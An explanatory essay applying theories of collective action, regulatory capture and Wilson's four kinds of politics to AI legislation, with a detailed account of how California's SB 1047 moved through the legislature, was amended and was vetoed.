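# Diffuse public interests and concentrated industry interests in AI lawmaking

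## What are diffuse and concentrated interests, and why do they fare differently?

Political scientists call an interest concentrated when a few parties each have a stake large enough to be worth fighting over, and diffuse when the stake is spread so thinly across many people that few find it worth acting on, however large the total. Rules on artificial intelligence often set the two against each other. A handful of companies train the most capable AI models and would bear most of the cost of safety rules, while almost everyone would benefit slightly from a lower risk of accidents and misuse. According to the best-known theories of such contests, which economists and political scientists have developed since the 1960s, the few beat the many more often than not.

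Suppose a rule would cost five companies $40 million each and be worth $10 to each of a state's 40 million residents. The companies would lose $200 million and the residents would gain $400 million, so a legislature that added up gains and losses would pass the rule. But legislators hear mostly from those who make the effort to contact them. Each company could save $40 million by defeating the rule, so it has reason to spend millions on lobbyists, lawyers and advertising. A resident who stands to gain $10 has almost no reason to spend an hour writing to a legislator, let alone to find out what is in the bill.

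### Olson's condition for joining in

The standard explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it together, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. Many social scientists had assumed that they would, much as individuals act on their own interests. But a group usually wants a collective good, which no one can feasibly withhold from the other members once one member has it. A favorable law is such a good. Residents who did nothing for the rule collect the same $10 as those who campaigned for it.

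A member of a group therefore has reason to contribute only if

Δp × F × V > C

where V is what the whole group would gain, F is the member's share of that gain, Δp is the amount by which the member's own effort raises the chance of success, and C is what the effort costs. Olson's own algebra leaves out the chance of success and treats the effort as buying the good outright, which gives F > C/V. Probability enters with his example of the small shareholder in a large corporation, who puts up with bad managers because an attempt to remove them would probably fail and, if it succeeded, would mostly enrich the other shareholders.

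Suppose one company's $2 million campaign lowers the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. The company has $40 million at stake, so the campaign is worth $4 million to it, twice the cost. At 5 points, the campaign would break even. Now suppose a resident values an hour at $20. The resident's entire stake is $10, so spending an hour supporting the rule would be a net loss even if it guaranteed passage. If the hour raises the rule's chance of passing by one in a million, a generous estimate, it is worth a thousandth of a cent to the resident.

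This can happen even when the residents care about the rule and understand what they stand to gain. If each of them gave ten cents, they would have $4 million to spend, at a cost of 1 percent of their potential gain, and all of them might well be better off. But no single ten-cent gift makes a visible difference, and a resident who keeps the money still enjoys the rule if it passes. Leaving others to pay for a benefit one will enjoy regardless is called free riding. Olson thought the nation-state was the hardest test of the idea, since it can draw on patriotism, ideology and a common culture. Yet he observed that no major state in modern history has been able to support itself through voluntary contributions instead of taxes.

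Companies free ride too. The campaign that is worth $4 million to the company paying for it is worth another $16 million to its four rivals, who paid nothing. Suppose a second $2 million would lower the rule's chances by only 3 more points. That is worth $6 million to the industry but only $1.2 million to any one company, so no company acting alone will pay for it. Olson concluded that small groups tend to get some of what they want, but less than would be best for them jointly, and that the largest member pays a disproportionate share of the cost because it has the most at stake. But five companies can agree to share the cost, because each will notice if another fails to pay.

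Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain from paying the whole cost alone, as each company would in the example. He called a group "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes, as with the residents. Between the two he placed "intermediate" groups, which may or may not organize. Larger groups are also harder to organize, because somebody has to find the members, get them to agree and pay a staff before the group achieves anything.

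Lobbying records from the late 1940s fit the argument. Excluding Indian tribes, 825 of the 1,247 organizations in a congressional index of lobbies represented business. The trade associations behind such lobbying were often tiny; of 421 in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. These figures count organizations and don't measure their success. Olson did not think that business as a whole ruled American politics, since it is itself a latent group. In his view, single industries won tariffs and tax loopholes that concerned only them, while the wider business community had failed to stop social-welfare laws and progressive taxation.

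Some very large groups do organize, which Olson explained by selective incentives, rewards or penalties that reach only those who do, or do not, contribute. A union has such an incentive if it can make membership a condition of the job. The American Medical Association offered doctors technical journals, educational conventions and help against malpractice suits, and Olson argued that its political power was a by-product of these services. His strongest example is the American Farm Bureau Federation, whose members had first call on the advice of county agents paid partly by the government. Membership fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933, although the organization was winning more legislation for farmers in those years than before. Olson attributed the fall to new limits on what the agents could do for the Bureau, which made it easier for nonmembers to get the same advice. The long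 farm depression may also have reduced membership.

Olson acknowledged gaps in his theory. He thought it of little use for explaining philanthropic lobbies, whose supporters act on behalf of others, or people who keep working for lost causes. In a footnote on utopian movements, he also raised the possibility that a tiny increase in the probability of an enormous benefit could make a member's contribution worthwhile. The condition above depends heavily on the size of the stake. If an hour of someone's time is worth $20 and has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome, spending it is worthwhile if they value the rule at more than $20 million. Few people value an ordinary regulation that highly, but some advocates of AI rules see that much at stake because they believe the technology could cause a catastrophe.

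### Why voters stay uninformed

The residents far outnumber the companies' executives at the polls, but people who would vote for a cause may not give money to it. Voting takes so little effort that, in Olson's view, many people do not consider the effort at all. He quoted Samuel Johnson's remark that the English of the eighteenth century would have voted to restore their exiled royal family but would not have given twenty shillings to do it.

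A vote helps the rule, though, only if the voter knows which candidates supported it, and finding out takes effort that the voter must again weigh against a small personal benefit. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), compared the voter with a traveler choosing between train and plane. The traveler gets what they choose, so a little research is worthwhile. A voter who studies transport policy gets the same policy as everyone who didn't, and can express a view on it only in infrequent elections that also involve hundreds of other issues. Economists call this rational ignorance, because for most people, learning more about most bills is not worth the time.

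Legislators adjust to this because, as the University of Chicago economist Stigler pointed out, they cannot keep their seats by relying on everyone who is made slightly worse off by oil import quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary shipyards. Most of those people will never notice how their representative voted, but an industry that loses its subsidy will put money and effort behind an opponent. In Stigler's account, democracy carries out the strong preferences of majorities and many strong preferences of minorities, but neglects weak preferences, whether a majority or a minority holds them.

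This is why political scientists distinguish between which side of an issue voters favor and the issue's salience, or how much weight they give it. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on American interest groups, reports that about 80 percent of both Democrats and Republicans told pollsters they favored stronger background checks on buyers at gun shows, yet Congress defeated the proposal several times. The National Rifle Association, which led the opposition, drew on both gun manufacturers and a mass membership that would vote on this one issue. So a large group can beat a larger one if its members care more, and money is only part of the explanation.

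### Stigler's theory and regulatory capture

Besides defending itself, an industry can gain from regulation, and this was Stigler's main interest. A government can lawfully compel people, which no company can do, and that power is valuable to any business able to direct it. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is designed and run mainly for the industry's benefit. He acknowledged that some rules were burdensome, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but considered them exceptional.

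Stigler listed four things that industries seek: cash subsidies, barriers to new competitors, measures against substitute products (such as butter producers' efforts to suppress margarine) and government help in fixing prices. Cash is often the least attractive. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion a year or more, though $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as well. Refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner it attracted. In return, an industry gives a political party the votes it needs and resources such as campaign money and jobs for party workers.

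The industry does not get everything it wants. Small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. Legal procedure also causes costly delays, and influential outsiders are heard too.

Stigler's evidence gave his thesis only limited support. He first examined the weight limits that states had set for trucks by the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from railroads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were better, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.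 This pattern looks more like a compromise among several interests, including railroads, than a law obtained by a single industry. Stigler then tested whether 11 occupations had obtained licensing laws earlier in states where they were larger and more urban. He admitted that the results were not robust; more than half of the estimated effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Stigler described a form of regulatory capture, in which lawmakers or agencies make or apply regulation to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. A standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress set up in 1938 with control over fares and the entry of new airlines. By 1971, Stigler noted, the board had not admitted a single new trunk carrier. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* says the board managed an airline cartel and consistently opposed lower fares. Yet in the 1970s the board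 became a testing ground for deregulation, and by 1985 it no longer existed. Passengers were still scattered and airlines still few, so the theory has trouble explaining the board's end, though it explains its first decades well.

### Wilson's four kinds of politics

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, believed that capture theory was too simple. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, an online guide to his work, he sent some of his students out in the late 1970s to test that theory and others like it by seeing how government agencies really set goals and enforced rules. The result was a 1980 book, also called *The Politics of Regulation*, with chapters by nine authors on nine regulatory programs. DeLong (1982), reviewing the book in *Models of Regulation*, thought one of Wilson's main reasons for writing it was that he expected capture theory to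 fail.

The chapters gave Wilson considerable evidence against capture theory. Lawyers, economists and engineers inside the agencies followed the standards of their own professions. Officials feared scandal and ridicule, and wrote rules to guard against them. Ideas that executives had picked up in college shaped their decisions years later. Wilson did not want to replace capture with another single cause. He wrote that one explanation for all regulatory politics would be "about as helpful as a single explanation of politics generally, or of disease." He conceded that he had chosen the agencies by no particular plan, so the chapters show that capture is not the only pattern, but not how common each pattern is.

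He sorted measures by whether their benefits go to a few or to many, and whether their costs fall on a few or on many, which gives four kinds of politics. He had first tried this scheme in an earlier book, *Political Organizations*. The examples in the table come from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, which itself sorts issues by which sides have organized, on the grounds that politics can change where costs and benefits fall.

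| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics: workplace safety rules | Entrepreneurial politics: the closing of tax loopholes in 1986 |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics: price supports for sugar | Majoritarian politics: the creation of Social Security in 1935 |

Client politics is the situation that Olson and Stigler described best. Sugar price supports add a little to each shopper's bill and bring large sums to a few growers. The growers defend the supports tirelessly, while most shoppers don't know they are paying for them. Workplace safety, by contrast, has an organized group on each side. Unions want safer conditions for their members, employers want to avoid the expense, and the wider public mostly watches.

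In majoritarian politics, neither side has a strong organized group, so general opinion and party majorities count for more. The creation of Social Security came close to this, in the middle of the Depression, when Democrats had very large majorities in Congress. But retired people are now among the best-organized groups in the country, and a proposal to cut their benefits meets concentrated opposition. Wilson described the general tendency in a passage excerpted in the University of Vermont's *James Q. Wilson's "The Rise of the Bureaucratic State" (1975)*. He argued that a program with particular beneficiaries creates political ties that make it exceptionally hard for a majority to change the program later.

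In entrepreneurial politics, many people would benefit from a measure and a few would bear the burden. Olson's reasoning implies that very few such measures should pass, but some do. The tax reform of 1986, for example, closed dozens of loopholes at once, even though each had its defenders. Wilson named this kind of politics after the policy entrepreneur, a person or group that spends time, money or reputation to put a measure on the agenda and build support for it on behalf of people who will not do so themselves. The invented rule with its five companies and 40 million residents belongs in this cell. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, also appear at first sight to belong here. Both placed duties on frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models above a size set in law, to protect everyone else's safety.

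## How can a dispersed public win in theory?

A public that seldom organizes can still win if, for a short time, legislators fear its votes more than they value an industry's support. In Wilson's account of entrepreneurial politics, an accident or scandal draws attention to a problem few people had thought about. A policy entrepreneur gives the public someone to blame and legislators a bill ready to pass. Voters who mildly favored such a law begin to care about it, and legislators act before the public loses interest.

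The political scientist V. O. Key used the term "latent opinion" for views that people hold but that don't affect politics until something stirs them. Suppose 60 percent of a legislator's usual voters favor a rule, and 1 in 100 of those would desert a legislator who opposed it. A legislator who opposed the rule would then lose 0.6 percent of their usual vote. If the industry's support would add 2 percent, the legislator sides with the industry. Now suppose a scandal raises the share of deserters to 1 in 20. The legislator would lose 3 percent by opposing the rule, and so switches sides, although no voter has changed their mind about the rule. Voters also haven't had to join or pay for anything, so Olson's free-riding problem matters much less.

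Charles Cameron points out in *Assessing the Lay of the Land* that an unorganized public can hold politicians to account only if it can trace a result to what they did. This is easy when there is a recorded vote, but harder when a bill dies quietly in committee.

A villain helps hold the public's attention. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, quotes earlier work in which Wilson expected the sponsors of such bills to focus on an "evil", embodied if possible in a corporation or industry. Wilson thought they would have little reason to compromise with the industry, because doing so would weaken the bill's moral appeal. The drawback, in his view, is that the politics of passing the bill shapes the remedy as much as analysis of the problem does.

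### Ralph Nader and auto safety

Until the 1960s, American efforts to reduce road deaths focused on better roads and more careful drivers. Carmakers supported this approach and regarded safety as a poor selling point, according to *A Moment in Time*, a Federal Highway Administration history (Weingroff, 2021). By 1966, nearly 50,000 people a year were dying on the roads. Future victims were almost impossible to organize, since nobody knew who would be in the next crash.

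Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, argued that drivers would always make mistakes, so cars should protect people in a crash. He had made the case against carmakers in a magazine article in 1959. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared in November 1965 and at first sold only modestly. A Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff had already begun to investigate by then. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) counts 11 hearings and 46 witnesses between March 1965 and March 1966. The argument, the evidence and a place to present them therefore existed before most of the public was paying attention.

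The scandal came from General Motors, which had hired private detectives through a lawyer to find something that would discredit Nader. They questioned his friends and relatives about his private life, and in February 1966 two men followed him into a Senate building. When the subcommittee's staff director heard about it, he told Ribicoff he thought it meant a strong auto safety bill would pass. On March 22 the company's head, James Roche, apologized at a nationally televised hearing, and Nader's book became a best-seller. The Senate passed the vehicle safety bill 76–0 in June, the House approved the final version 365–0, and President Lyndon Johnson signed it on September 9. Weingroff notes that the trade paper *Automotive News* called the law much stronger than anyone could have imagined 15 months earlier.

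That year the president of Campbell Soup dismissed Nader's campaign as a fad like the hula hoop and predicted that people would probably be on to something else in six months (quoted in Bollier 2004, *Citizen Action and Other Big Ideas*). Congress passed a bill that was signed into law less than six months after the televised hearing.

A law might have passed without the scandal, since Johnson had sent Congress his own proposals on March 2, a week before General Motors admitted to the investigation. The scandal more plausibly made the law stronger. Johnson's bill would have allowed the government to set safety standards for cars, whereas the final act required it to. The near-unanimous votes also suggest that members with doubts did not want to be seen defending General Motors. But this depended on a blunder by the industry, which reformers can't plan for.

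### Windows of opportunity and quiet politics

Nader's years of preparation fit John Kingdon's account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely independently of one another. Occasionally a crisis or a change of mood opens a window, and an entrepreneur with a proposal ready can bring the three together. If no proposal is ready, the window closes. The Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011 attracted enormous attention, but the protesters could not agree on a program, and in Cameron's judgment they had no effect on public policy.

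Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, has studied what happens when no window is open. His book's main finding, restated in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), is that business has less power over an issue when voters pay more attention to it. He calls contests over issues that few voters follow "quiet politics". According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a discussion of the book, managers win these contests because they have the capacity to lobby and because legislators and reporters defer to their expertise. Once voters are watching, a legislator has to satisfy them too, and technical knowledge counts for less.

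Mark A. Smith's research on the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, supports the same conclusion. He examined well over 2,000 issues on which the Chamber took a position. According to American Affairs' summary, the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, because the issues that unite business are often ones voters care about.

Public attention doesn't always favor reformers, though. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) describes a Swiss popular vote on an inheritance tax that business associations opposed. The associations argued that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms, the press took up the argument, and public opinion turned against the tax.

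Culpepper and Taeku Lee of Harvard have since tested whether scandals change opinion, work they discuss in an interview, Grossmann's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026). In surveys across six countries, they showed some respondents published news stories about real corporate scandals. Those who read the stories supported regulation more than those who did not. Lee had expected stories about individual victims to be more powerful, but they made little difference. Respondents answered soon after reading, so the experiments are better evidence that scandals change opinion than that such changes affect laws.

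For the second step, Culpepper relies on case studies. In 2010 Senator Carl Levin's subcommittee published emails in which Goldman Sachs employees disparaged an investment the bank was selling to its clients. Republicans had been blocking the financial reform bill later known as Dodd-Frank. They still disliked the bill after the hearing, but nobody wanted to defend Goldman Sachs on television, and they stopped blocking it within days.

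The effect is weaker where an issue or a company's leader already divides the parties. In *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'*, Culpepper told Gultasli that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX produced no common demand for regulation, partly because many people saw its founder as a Democratic donor. He described scandals as "temporary punctuations" in a politics that business usually dominates. In 2018, for example, Washington exempted more banks from some of Dodd-Frank's requirements. One of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023.

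In Kempf's *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), Culpepper argues that the American public wants AI regulated while elites do not. He thinks AI could produce larger scandals than any he has studied, and names lost jobs, a financial crash and an AI-assisted attack that disables hospitals as possible triggers.

### Cameron's revision

Wilson looked at how costs and benefits fall, while Cameron asks which sides are organized. He considers a group organized if it understands its interests, has a practical program, can act together, and can reward or punish politicians. In these terms, entrepreneurial politics is a contest in which only a measure's opponents are organized. Cameron argues that the supporters usually can't win such a contest. They first have to organize, which turns it into interest-group politics. If they can then break up the opposing coalition, it becomes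 client politics, in which only the supporters are organized and the measure has its best chance. Cameron calls changing a contest in this way "judo politics".

The 1986 tax reform, for example, lowered rates as well as closing loopholes, so taxpayers who stood to gain from the lower rates gave it organized support. Cameron also cites drugs for rare diseases. Patients had little influence until Representative Henry Waxman and others helped them organize, and Congress then subsidized the development of these "orphan" drugs.

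Coalitions are useful because groups have different resources. Companies have money but few votes, and mass-membership organizations have votes but are expensive to run. Public-interest groups have little of either, whoever funds them, but can sometimes arouse latent public opinion. A sponsor can also amend a bill to make an opponent neutral. Cameron and Wilson disagree about such compromises. If Wilson is right that they lose the public, successful bills should keep their strongest provisions, whereas Cameron's view implies that bills should become milder as sponsors make concessions to opponents.

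The auto safety bill supports Wilson on this point, since it became stronger on its way through Congress. It fits Cameron's scheme awkwardly, because Nader had no mass organization in 1966 and Cameron himself dates the groups around Nader from about 1970. Counting Ribicoff's subcommittee, with its staff and televised hearings, as a substitute for an organization would make the theory very hard to refute, because almost every successful bill has help of that kind. A fair test therefore has to establish who is organized before the vote.

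Cameron also has no measurements of how much organization improves the odds, and he describes his chart of them as conceptual. He thinks the best-designed study available may be Paul Burstein's from 2014, which followed a random sample of proposals before Congress in 1989–90. Most of the proposals failed, and no type of advocacy predicted success well. But Burstein relied on public accounts such as newspaper reports, so he would have missed most quiet lobbying.

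### Delay, fear and veto points

Since public attention fades, opponents can often win by waiting. Cameron expects them to argue that nobody should make important decisions in the heat of a crisis, and to call for more study. They may also stoke fear of change by warning that costs will explode, side effects will be terrible, or people will lose some freedom. Calls for study can help an industry even when a study takes place. Culpepper observes that companies appoint many members of expert committees, and that some members are managers themselves. These arguments are not always tactical, since Wilson's remark about how such remedies take shape implies that a law written in anger may well be a bad one.

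Fear and delay work especially well in American politics because a bill has to pass so many veto points. In a state legislature, these might be a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, followed by the governor's decision. If a bill has an 80 percent chance at each of the five stages, its chance of becoming law is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

or about one in three. The table shows how this invented bill fares when something changes.

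| | Chance at each stage | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% at all five | 33% |
| Supporters make one stage certain | 100% at one, 80% at four | 41% |
| Opponents halve the chance at one stage | 40% at one, 80% at four | 16% |
| Attention fades as the bill advances | 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% | 7% |

Opponents can concentrate on the one committee chair or governor most likely to agree with them, while supporters have to win at every stage. Multiplying the odds assumes that the stages are independent. In practice, whatever persuades one chamber will often persuade the other, so a popular bill's real chance is probably better than 33 percent, though it can't exceed 80 percent.

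Supporters can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 33 percent chance of success, three attempts give a 70 percent chance that at least one succeeds. That may be why Culpepper, speaking to Grossmann, named tenacity as the trait that successful entrepreneurs share. But persistence alone may not be enough. By his count, about 200 bills to improve American food hygiene failed between 1880 and 1900, and Congress acted only in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed conditions in the meatpacking industry.

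In some states, supporters of a law can bypass the legislature by taking it to the voters. In 2018 the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had taken data on nearly 90 million Facebook users. Alastair Mactaggart, a California property developer, was then promoting a privacy ballot measure in the state. Facing a public vote, technology companies negotiated a compromise, which the legislature passed. According to Gultasli's interview, when later amendments threatened to weaken the law, Mactaggart took a second measure to the voters in 2020 and won.

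### Objections to the scheme

Cameron dropped Wilson's categories because politics partly determines how costs and benefits are distributed. The sponsors of an AI bill, for instance, decide how concentrated its costs will be when they set the minimum size of developer it covers. A law can also create its own defenders. Under the first President Bush's acid rain program, power plants that burned cleaner coal could sell pollution permits to dirtier plants. The sellers kept defending the program long after the public had forgotten it.

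A measure's classification also depends on the baseline. Gustavsson gives the example of a cut in Sweden's tax rate on high incomes from 65 to 60 percent. The cut benefits a few at the majority's expense if the baseline is the existing rate, which is how the participants saw it, but a 60 percent rate takes from the few to benefit the many if the baseline is no income tax. Analysts can still use the scheme if they compare a particular draft with current law and reclassify it when either changes.

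Peter Schuck, a legal scholar who reviewed Wilson's book, raised a more troublesome objection by asking what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. DeLong called the question crucial and the situation common. It is especially common with AI. In the invented example, the rule would be worth $10 to each of 40 million residents and cost five companies $200 million. Suppose its whole benefit comes from lowering the chance of a $400 billion accident by 1 in 1,000, which is worth $400 million. If the true reduction is 1 in 100,000, the benefit is only $4 million, or ten cents a resident, which is far less than the rule costs. If no such accident has ever happened, there is little evidence to show which reduction is right.

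The costs may be just as uncertain. Startups that the rule does not cover may fear that the legislature will later extend it to them, or that the AI models they rent will become more expensive. Because people organize around what they expect to happen, an industry can enlarge the opposition by persuading thousands of startups that they will bear some of the costs. So the scheme has to classify contests by what people believe about costs and benefits, and both sides will try to change those beliefs.

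Explanations based on interests also leave out ideas, whose importance Wilson himself stressed. As long as people blamed road deaths on "the nut behind the wheel", as safety advocates put it, there was no obvious reason to regulate cars, however many people died. Nader held carmakers responsible, which few people had done before. DeLong adds that theories of regulation can alter politics too, and that the spread of capture theory greatly affected regulatory politics in the 1960s and 1970s. However, one can nearly always find an idea that explains a result afterward. Explanations based on ideas are more convincing when people act against their own material interests.

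### Predictions for AI laws

Taken together, these arguments lead to predictions that the fights over AI laws can confirm or refute:

1. Most bills that impose costs on a few AI companies for the public's benefit will fail. Those that pass will usually follow an accident, a scandal or some other event that raises salience. Regular successes without such an event would count against Wilson and Culpepper.
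2. Large majorities in polls will not be enough to pass a bill. Legislators will respond when they think voters might punish them over the issue.
3. Winning bills will have organized supporters before the decisive vote, or will face a divided industry. A united industry's defeat by an unorganized public would contradict Cameron.
4. If Cameron is right about compromise, bills will pass after sponsors have softened them enough to neutralize some opponents. If Wilson is right, softened bills will lose public support and do no better.
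5. Opponents will more often ask for delay, further study or a different approach than deny that AI needs any rules. They will stop more bills at a single veto point, such as a committee or a governor's desk, than by winning floor votes.
6. Companies will get more of what they want in stages that few people follow, such as committee amendments and the writing of detailed regulations, than in well-publicized votes.
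7. If Schuck's objection is as serious for AI as it appears, companies facing similar costs will take different positions, and businesses that a bill exempts will still oppose it.
8. After a law passes, attention will fade and the industry will try to weaken it. The law will last longer if it has given some organized group a reason to defend it.

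## Why did SB 1047 pass the legislature and then fall to a veto?

SB 1047 won all nine of its committee and floor votes in the California legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post giving the supporters' side, says the bill came about partly because an acquaintance of the blogger explained the risks of AI to a state senator. Wilson's account gives little reason to expect that such a bill would reach the governor's desk, because no AI disaster had yet aroused the public.

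### What the bill required

The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these would have been models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, could also have created a covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that no model above the main threshold publicly existed yet.

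SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

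A developer of a covered model had four main sets of duties:

- Before training, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol, with sensitive parts removed.
- Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
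- From 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.
- It had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and file a yearly statement of compliance.

The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, not those that other people had downloaded. The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A court might also award damages. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers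 who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

### The amendments

Wiener's bill went through ten amended versions, five in each chamber, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The original February version would have required developers to determine before training whether they could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", and to answer to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Wiener had dropped the hazardous capability test by July 3, and he changed the bill again in August.

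| | Version of July 3 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No division; developers report to the attorney general, and a nine-member board approves regulations |
| Standard for safety protocols | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Compliance statement | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
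| Penalties of 10 and 30 percent | For violations in general | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations | Cost must also exceed $10 million |
| Safety protocol | Copy goes to the division | Developer publishes a redacted copy |
| Yearly audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Prices of models and cloud computing | Uniform public price lists | No rule |
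| CalCompute, a public computing cluster | Consultants commissioned to create it | Consortium to plan a framework for it |

Legislative staff wrote that the Assembly's amendments "drastically narrow the requirements imposed on developers." But some of the amendments expanded the requirements by moving audits earlier and making developers publish their protocols.

Wiener worked on amendments with the AI company Anthropic, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). In a letter that July, Anthropic had asked him to remove the Frontier Model Division and to limit enforcement that came before any harm. The cost threshold for fine-tuning helped people who build on open-source models, which anyone may download and modify. The California Chamber of Commerce, on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, acknowledged that recent amendments had taken important steps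 in response to the open-source community, but it still opposed the bill.

It is less clear who wanted the other changes, though cost may explain some of them. State agencies had estimated that the division and its board would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, and CalCompute about $7.5 million in its first year. CalCompute and the price lists were also the parts of the bill that offered benefits to startups. Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, had argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power and large models, and that fair and transparent pricing would protect smaller firms. Dropping the price lists and scaling back CalCompute gave startups less reason to support the bill, though many had already come out against it in June, when it still included both provisions.

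### Nine votes in favor

The official tallies are as follows; press accounts sometimes give slightly different ones.

| Date in 2024 | Stage | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| May 21 | Senate floor | 32 | 1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
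| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| August 28 | Assembly floor | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Senate floor, on the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 |

The bill passed the legislature partly because few opponents noticed it at first. For the first hearing, committee staff listed 41 supporting organizations and only nine opponents, all of them trade or business associations. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), a political newsletter from June, reported that the bill had passed the Senate without major resistance. Culpepper expects business to do best when the public isn't paying attention, but in this case much of the industry's own inattention helped the people who had prepared the bill.

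The bill's narrow scope also helped it pass. Assembly staff told members that it affected only models costing more than $100 million to train, and that its safety protocols resembled procedures the developers already claimed to follow. *SB 1047* (2024), which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for the June hearing, opened with a warning from current and former employees of frontier AI companies about the technology's dangers. Such warnings weaken an industry's usual advantage in expertise, because legislators who doubt the companies' engineers no longer have to rely on outsiders who know less.

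Support for SB 1047 slipped over the summer. Of the nine senators who voted no in August, one had opposed the bill in May, six had not voted then, and two had voted yes, including Josh Becker, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley. In the Assembly, one member who had backed the bill in committee voted no on the floor, and three others who had backed it did not vote. A California bill needs a majority of all members, so not voting has the same effect as voting no, and it may give less offense. SB 1047 needed 41 votes in the Assembly and got 48, so the opponents' campaign had made a difference but was not close to stopping the bill there.

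A vote for the bill was also less risky if a member expected Newsom to veto it. Adam Kovacevich, head of the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, publicly predicted a veto, Pluribus News reported. Some legislators may have voted for the bill to please supporters, expecting that it would not become law. How many did so is unknown, but the possibility makes the 48 Assembly votes weaker evidence of commitment than they appear. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had won enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, and the legislature had not overridden a veto for more than 40 years.

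### Supporters and opponents

By the time of the veto, the staff list contained 43 supporters and about 160 opponents. Opponents accounted for almost all the growth, and most of the new names were startups. Few of these companies could have afforded to train a covered model, and Wiener said the vast majority of AI startups would have no new duties.

Many of the startups were linked to Y Combinator, a San Francisco company that invests in very young firms. Y Combinator's head of public policy said its letter against the bill had come together among founders in under 48 hours, and presented it as the voice of "Little Tech". Olson's theory helps explain this speed. Startups are numerous and scattered, but Y Combinator already knew its founders, could reach them at once and employed someone to deal with government. The people the bill would have protected had no such organizer for their interest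 in AI safety.

The founders feared indirect effects. According to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), opponents argued that compliance costs could cripple startups and other small businesses. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, wrote for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that developers would be legally liable for how other people used or modified their models. A startup that built on an open-source model might then lose access to it if the developer judged publication too risky. Assembly staff replied that the bill did not impose strict liability for harm by third parties, which would have held developers liable however careful they had been. The final version required reasonable care, but nobody knew how a court would apply that standard to a model that thousands of other people had modified.

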